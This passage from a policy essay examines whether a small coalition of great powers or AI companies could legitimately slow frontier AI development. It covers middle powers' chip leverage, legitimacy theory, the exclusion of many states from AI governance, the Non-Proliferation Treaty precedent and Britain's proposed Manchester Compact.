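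The middle powers might win access to AI by threatening to switch sides, but this threat is poorly suited to restraining AI development, because carrying it out would speed up China's development and could make the race closer. To slow both superpowers, the middle powers would have to threaten to supply neither, and so to give up both markets.

Dylan's study of ASML suggests that even a monopoly provides little leverage over Washington. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher controls. Through its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML's machines depend on such technology throughout. Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things:

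- The leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies.
- Losing that supply would hurt the leading power more than it would hurt the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough.

ASML meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, because an EUV embargo could badly damage American AI but would also ruin ASML's business. The Netherlands probably fails the third, since the United States could retaliate through finance or defence as well as technology.

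The chip-producing states would be less vulnerable to retaliation if they acted together. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all refused to supply the United States, Washington could not punish them without disrupting most of its own chip supply. The embargo could also survive some defections. If Japan resumed exports, for example, Taiwan's refusal would still block most new chips. But each state would know that Washington could offer better protection or trade terms to the first one to give in.

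Brookings recommends that middle powers never use their position as a threat, because doing so would invite confrontation. It expects Washington to respond even to a mild attempt at independence, perhaps by restricting access to chips or using security ties to discourage members. In June 2026, an American order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

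Even a united embargo by the middle powers could only slow the growth of American AI, not stop it, because the United States would keep its existing data centres, which hold the largest stock of AI chips in the world. American companies could keep training models on them for years, though they would find it harder to increase their computing power.

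## Is a coalition of great powers or companies legitimate?

A coalition can benefit all its members and hold together without having any right to decide for everyone else. The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. The leading AI companies answer mainly to their shareholders and to the governments of the countries where they operate. Yet either group's decision about how fast to develop AI would affect people everywhere. Moving too fast would endanger them too, and moving too slowly would delay new medicines.

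Critics object on three grounds:

- The procedural objection is that people who bear the risk have no say in how much of it the coalition accepts.
- The distributive objection is that a small group may write the rules to keep its own lead.
- The trust objection is that the members created the danger, which is a poor qualification for judging it.

### When does an institution have the right to rule?

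*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. An institution can have this right without being perfectly just, and people can mistakenly believe that an institution has it.

By this definition, a coalition has less to justify as long as its members limit only themselves. Two countries that stop training larger models are not giving orders to anyone else. They begin to rule others when they deny chips to outsiders, demand to inspect foreign data centres, or threaten to sabotage a project that breaks their limits.

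Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy. Requiring every state's consent would give a veto to tyrannies, which have no right to speak for their own people. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy may have no real choice but to join, and people in undemocratic countries would still have no voice. A global democracy would solve that problem, but the institutions and shared public debate it needs do not exist.

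Their own standard starts from a presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. Its claim is stronger if it

- does not persist in violating basic human rights
- provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better
- behaves as it says it will.

Because outsiders often cannot check these things for themselves, the institution also has to explain its decisions and publish enough information for critics to challenge even its goals. A pact between the United States and China that imposed limits on Europe, India and Brazil without their support would initially be presumed illegitimate.

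The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a simpler distinction between legitimacy from participation and legitimacy from results. People may accept a decision because they had a part in it or because it serves them well. A small coalition has to rely mostly on results, but preventing a catastrophe produces no visible result. If A and B cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the outcome is the same 96 times out of 100 as it would have been without them. Unlike a central bank, which can show that inflation is low, the coalition can point only to a forecast. A government that rejects the forecast has no reason to credit the coalition, so the coalition needs participation and openness more than its small size suggests.

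### Who has no say?

Most states have had little part in making international rules for AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent initiatives outside the United Nations and found that 118 of the 193 member states belonged to none of them.

| UN regional group | States in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
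| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

Only seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives, but that number overstates the exclusion. One initiative was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have belonged to all seven. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI and two General Assembly resolutions. The regional pattern is stronger evidence of exclusion.

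A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* said that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". This is as true of an AI race as of a pact between great powers or companies. Anyone who objects that Kenya had no vote on a joint pause should object at least as strongly that it had no vote on the race. The procedural objection is therefore a reason to change who decides, but it doesn't support racing.

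The United Nations has since included every member state in the discussion. In July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. A new scientific panel of 40 experts from all five UN regions presented its first report at the Dialogue.

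Neither body has power over AI developers. The panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The panel has a three-year term, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

In the consultations before Geneva, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' own AI capacity first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Zambia's representative told a UN briefing in July that computing power was the main constraint for most African countries, as China Daily (2026) reported. Pakistan's ambassador said that developing countries needed the means to build and adapt AI themselves, as well as finished products. A coalition that only slows frontier AI development does not offer these governments what they asked for.

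### Would the rules protect the members' lead?

Chinese officials have made the distributive objection most prominently. In Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against a "new historical injustice" (李, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). In October, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently (Xinhua, 2026, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*).

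Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei's September essay on pacing also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing could see this as a request to slow down and stay behind. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

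China's argument would be harder to defend if it joined a pact with the United States, because the two countries would then be deciding for the rest and other governments could cite Guo's principle against it. China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is open to all countries, but its 29 founding signatories include no Western states. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also saw few African members and thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments.

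Within countries, critics make the same objection by accusing companies of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared AI executives who call for regulation to bootleggers, who profited from the alcohol ban that Baptists sincerely supported. Rules, he argued, could protect these executives from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2025, the investor David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

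The Logic quoted a similar warning from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a small number of companies from the American West Coast and China could end up controlling AI. These critics had interests of their own. Investors fund the start-ups that rules might burden, and Meta was then giving away the weights of its models.

Critics of big technology firms also suspect capture, but unlike Andreessen, they want stronger rules. Karpf thinks that the race is dangerous and that Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf wants the government, not the industry, to write the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

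One way to judge a proposed rule is by which developers it burdens most. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. A ban on training models beyond today's frontier immediately restricts the leading companies but doesn't yet affect the start-up.

A slowdown that sets a fixed ceiling lets followers catch up, while one that slows everyone equally keeps the leaders ahead. A ceiling is therefore easier to defend to outsiders, but less acceptable to the leading companies and to an American government that insists on keeping its lead.

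### Can the builders of the danger set its limits?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and trying to gather power "in the name of the greater good".

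The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside safety researchers. This breadth is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread. But the signatories could not agree on what should replace the company's plans, since some want a halt and others want more speed.

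The charge of broken pledges matters because Buchanan and Keohane require a legitimate institution to behave as it says it will. Anthropic may have had a strategic reason to drop its promise to pause alone, but outsiders cannot tell whether that reason is an excuse. A company would be easier to trust if it stated its conditions for pausing at the start, including which rivals must also slow down and what evidence of this it would accept.

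The members created the danger, and it is harder to know what follows from that. Only they can supply the restraint, so a coalition has to include them. But others could decide how much restraint is enough and check that the members comply. Factory owners, for example, have to install the filters themselves, but the public can set the pollution limit and send inspectors.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent inspectors. He asks who will pay them, when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the industry's funders match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on those funders. If the pay is much lower, evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The evaluators had not started work when he wrote, so his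 argument is a prediction, but auditors have faced the same temptation often enough to make it plausible.

### The case for starting small

Moisés Naím made the general case for small groups in *Minilateralism* (2009). Citing years of failed negotiations on trade and climate, he proposed inviting the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem, which is close to looking for k. A small group can act sooner and agree on stricter terms, since it doesn't have to weaken them to satisfy the most reluctant of 193 governments.

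Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives this argument some weight because it compares an institution with feasible alternatives, and a worldwide treaty that arrived after the danger would not be one. They also suggest that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting without rules than from those acting within an institution.

Defenders add that outsiders become safer without giving anything up. In the five-actor example, C, D and E each gain 4.0 from the restraint of A and B. But that figure leaves out what outsiders lose from slower AI. If a poor country loses 1.0 through delayed medicine and growth, it still has a net gain of 3.0. If it loses 5.0, it has a net loss of 1.0 from a pact it never agreed to. A country that estimates the risk at 1% instead of 5% gains only 0.8 from the pact, so even the smaller loss would leave it worse off.

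A third defence is that a small coalition can admit more members later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, now has 166. But late entrants have to accept rules that others wrote. Buchanan and Keohane cite research on the trade talks of 1986–94 which found that poor countries' consent was merely nominal, because staying out would have been so costly.

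In 2012, the political scientist Robyn Eckersley proposed a compromise for climate talks. The negotiating group would stay small but include the countries most vulnerable to climate change as well as those that contribute most to it. For AI, the most vulnerable countries are harder to identify, because a catastrophe could strike everyone. Regional groups could choose a few representatives instead.

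### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, then negotiated with other countries. The treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept international inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

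The outsiders won some of these terms. The 1967 drafts had no binding article on disarmament and no end date. After pressure from countries including Mexico and Italy, the final treaty included the disarmament promise and ran for 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it.

Judged by how few countries have nuclear weapons, the bargain succeeded. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

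The nuclear states have honoured their commitments less well. Their stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five the treaty recognises has disarmed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost their strongest bargaining tool. India, which never joined, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has joined it.

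Resentment has also weakened inspections. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a protocol giving its inspectors wider access. Brazil announced in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no additional restrictions until the nuclear states made progress on disarmament.

An AI coalition would start from a fairer position than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because its founders would give something up before asking anything of others. But it could quickly lose that advantage. Under MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs, countries that already had powerful models would keep them, much as countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept theirs under the treaty.

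The outsiders would also have less bargaining power than in 1968, when the superpowers had to offer something because dozens of countries might otherwise have built a bomb. If two countries can make an AI pact profitable by themselves, they have little immediate reason to offer the others anything, so a small k makes it easier to set unfair terms as well as to reach an agreement.

### How resentment raises k

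Outsiders can still resist a pact they consider illegitimate. A country might invite developers to move there, or refuse to let inspectors see its data centres.

Suppose that some of the danger the members remove reappears in such countries. In the five-actor example, A and B remove 80% of the risk, which is worth 4.0 to each and costs each 3.5. If a tenth of the danger they remove reappears, the benefit to each falls to 3.6 and the pair still profits. If a fifth reappears, the benefit falls to 3.2, which is less than the cost, so they need C to profit.

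| Share of the removed danger that reappears elsewhere | Smallest profitable coalition |
|---|---|
| 10% | A and B |
| 20% | A, B and C |
| 25% | A, B, C and D |
| 28% | All five |
| More than 30% | None |

This assumes that the same share reappears whoever joins. In practice, a larger and more representative coalition would probably provoke less resistance.

Countries that refuse inspections can weaken an agreement by more than their share of computing power suggests. Suppose that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation anywhere they can look, but a fifth of the world's suitable computing power is in countries that keep them out. A member planning to cheat would choose one of those countries, so the chance of catching it could fall close to zero, rather than the 72% expected if violations were spread evenly across the world's suitable computing power. The United States and China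 might then need those countries' cooperation before they could trust each other.

Few countries outside the United States and China now have enough computing power to make this threat serious, but it will grow as chips spread and methods improve. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates in Shanghai were already warning about emerging markets being cut off from advanced computing. A founding pair could therefore ignore legitimacy at first but face the consequences later, when it needs these other countries more.

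### What would make a small coalition more acceptable?

Open accession means that any state accepting the rules can join with the same rights as the founders. The founders give up little by offering it, but it does not give outsiders much reason to join, since C would still be better off free-riding. The rights also have to be equal in practice, because a rule that lets founders keep computing power or models forbidden to newcomers would repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into two classes.

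Benefit-sharing gives outsiders something immediate. It also goes to countries with no advanced AI to restrain, unlike transfers that persuade a reluctant developer to hold back. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) finds the record of past benefit-sharing discouraging. Poorer countries have shared genetic resources for medical research, for instance, but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that AI benefit-sharing will become another contest for influence between the United States and China and leave recipients dependent on one of them.

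China's existing offers are small. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. Split evenly among about 130 countries, that is roughly eight places per country each year, which would do little about the shortage of computing power that Zambia described.

Computing power is also the hardest benefit for a safety coalition to give. Chips would help recipients build their own systems, including dangerous ones. Access to models over the internet is safer, but the provider can withdraw it. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, want reassurance about continued access after the US government held up an Anthropic model. A shared computing centre under international supervision might give recipients a firmer claim to computing power while keeping dangerous training runs visible.

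How much A and B can spend on everyone else depends on how great they think the danger is. At a risk of 5%, each gains only 0.5 from the pact, so together they could spend at most 1.0 without ending up worse off. At a risk of 10%, they could spend up to 9.0.

Outside oversight addresses the trust objection most directly. An international body could meet Karpf's concern about pay by funding evaluators through a levy on developers and barring evaluators from working for a company they had recently inspected. The coalition could publish its limits, its reasons and the number of violations while keeping dangerous technical details secret. The UN scientific panel could review the evidence, but it would need a longer term and access to information that companies don't currently have to provide.

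An expiry date forces members to justify the pact again. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution. But a fixed end date is dangerous in a race, because each member has reason to prepare for when the limits expire. A better design might let the founders' special voting rights expire while the limits on AI continue until members vote to change them. In 1995, by contrast, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made both the founders' privileges and the limits on other states permanent.

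### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to negotiate through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the prime minister, has presented the country as an honest broker. Britain is less neutral than that suggests, since it belongs to all seven initiatives in the UN's count and is home to Google DeepMind.

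The proposed Manchester Compact has four parts, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

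The G20 is a reasonable compromise between a coalition of two countries and one of all 193 UN members. It includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Because the European Union and the African Union are also members, about half the world's states have at least an indirect seat, though Taiwan does not.

The compact would help most with trust, because independent checks and incident reports could give outsiders evidence about the companies that does not come from the companies themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The compact's four parts do not share computing power, give non-members a vote, or require anyone to slow down, though they could make later restraint easier to verify.

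American support is uncertain. In September, under the United States' presidency, the G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which emphasises productivity and economic growth. Getting the same governments to agree on independent checks may take longer than Burnham thinks is safe. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports him saying that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow. Britain is nonetheless putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A delay at the G20 could therefore also delay binding rules at home.
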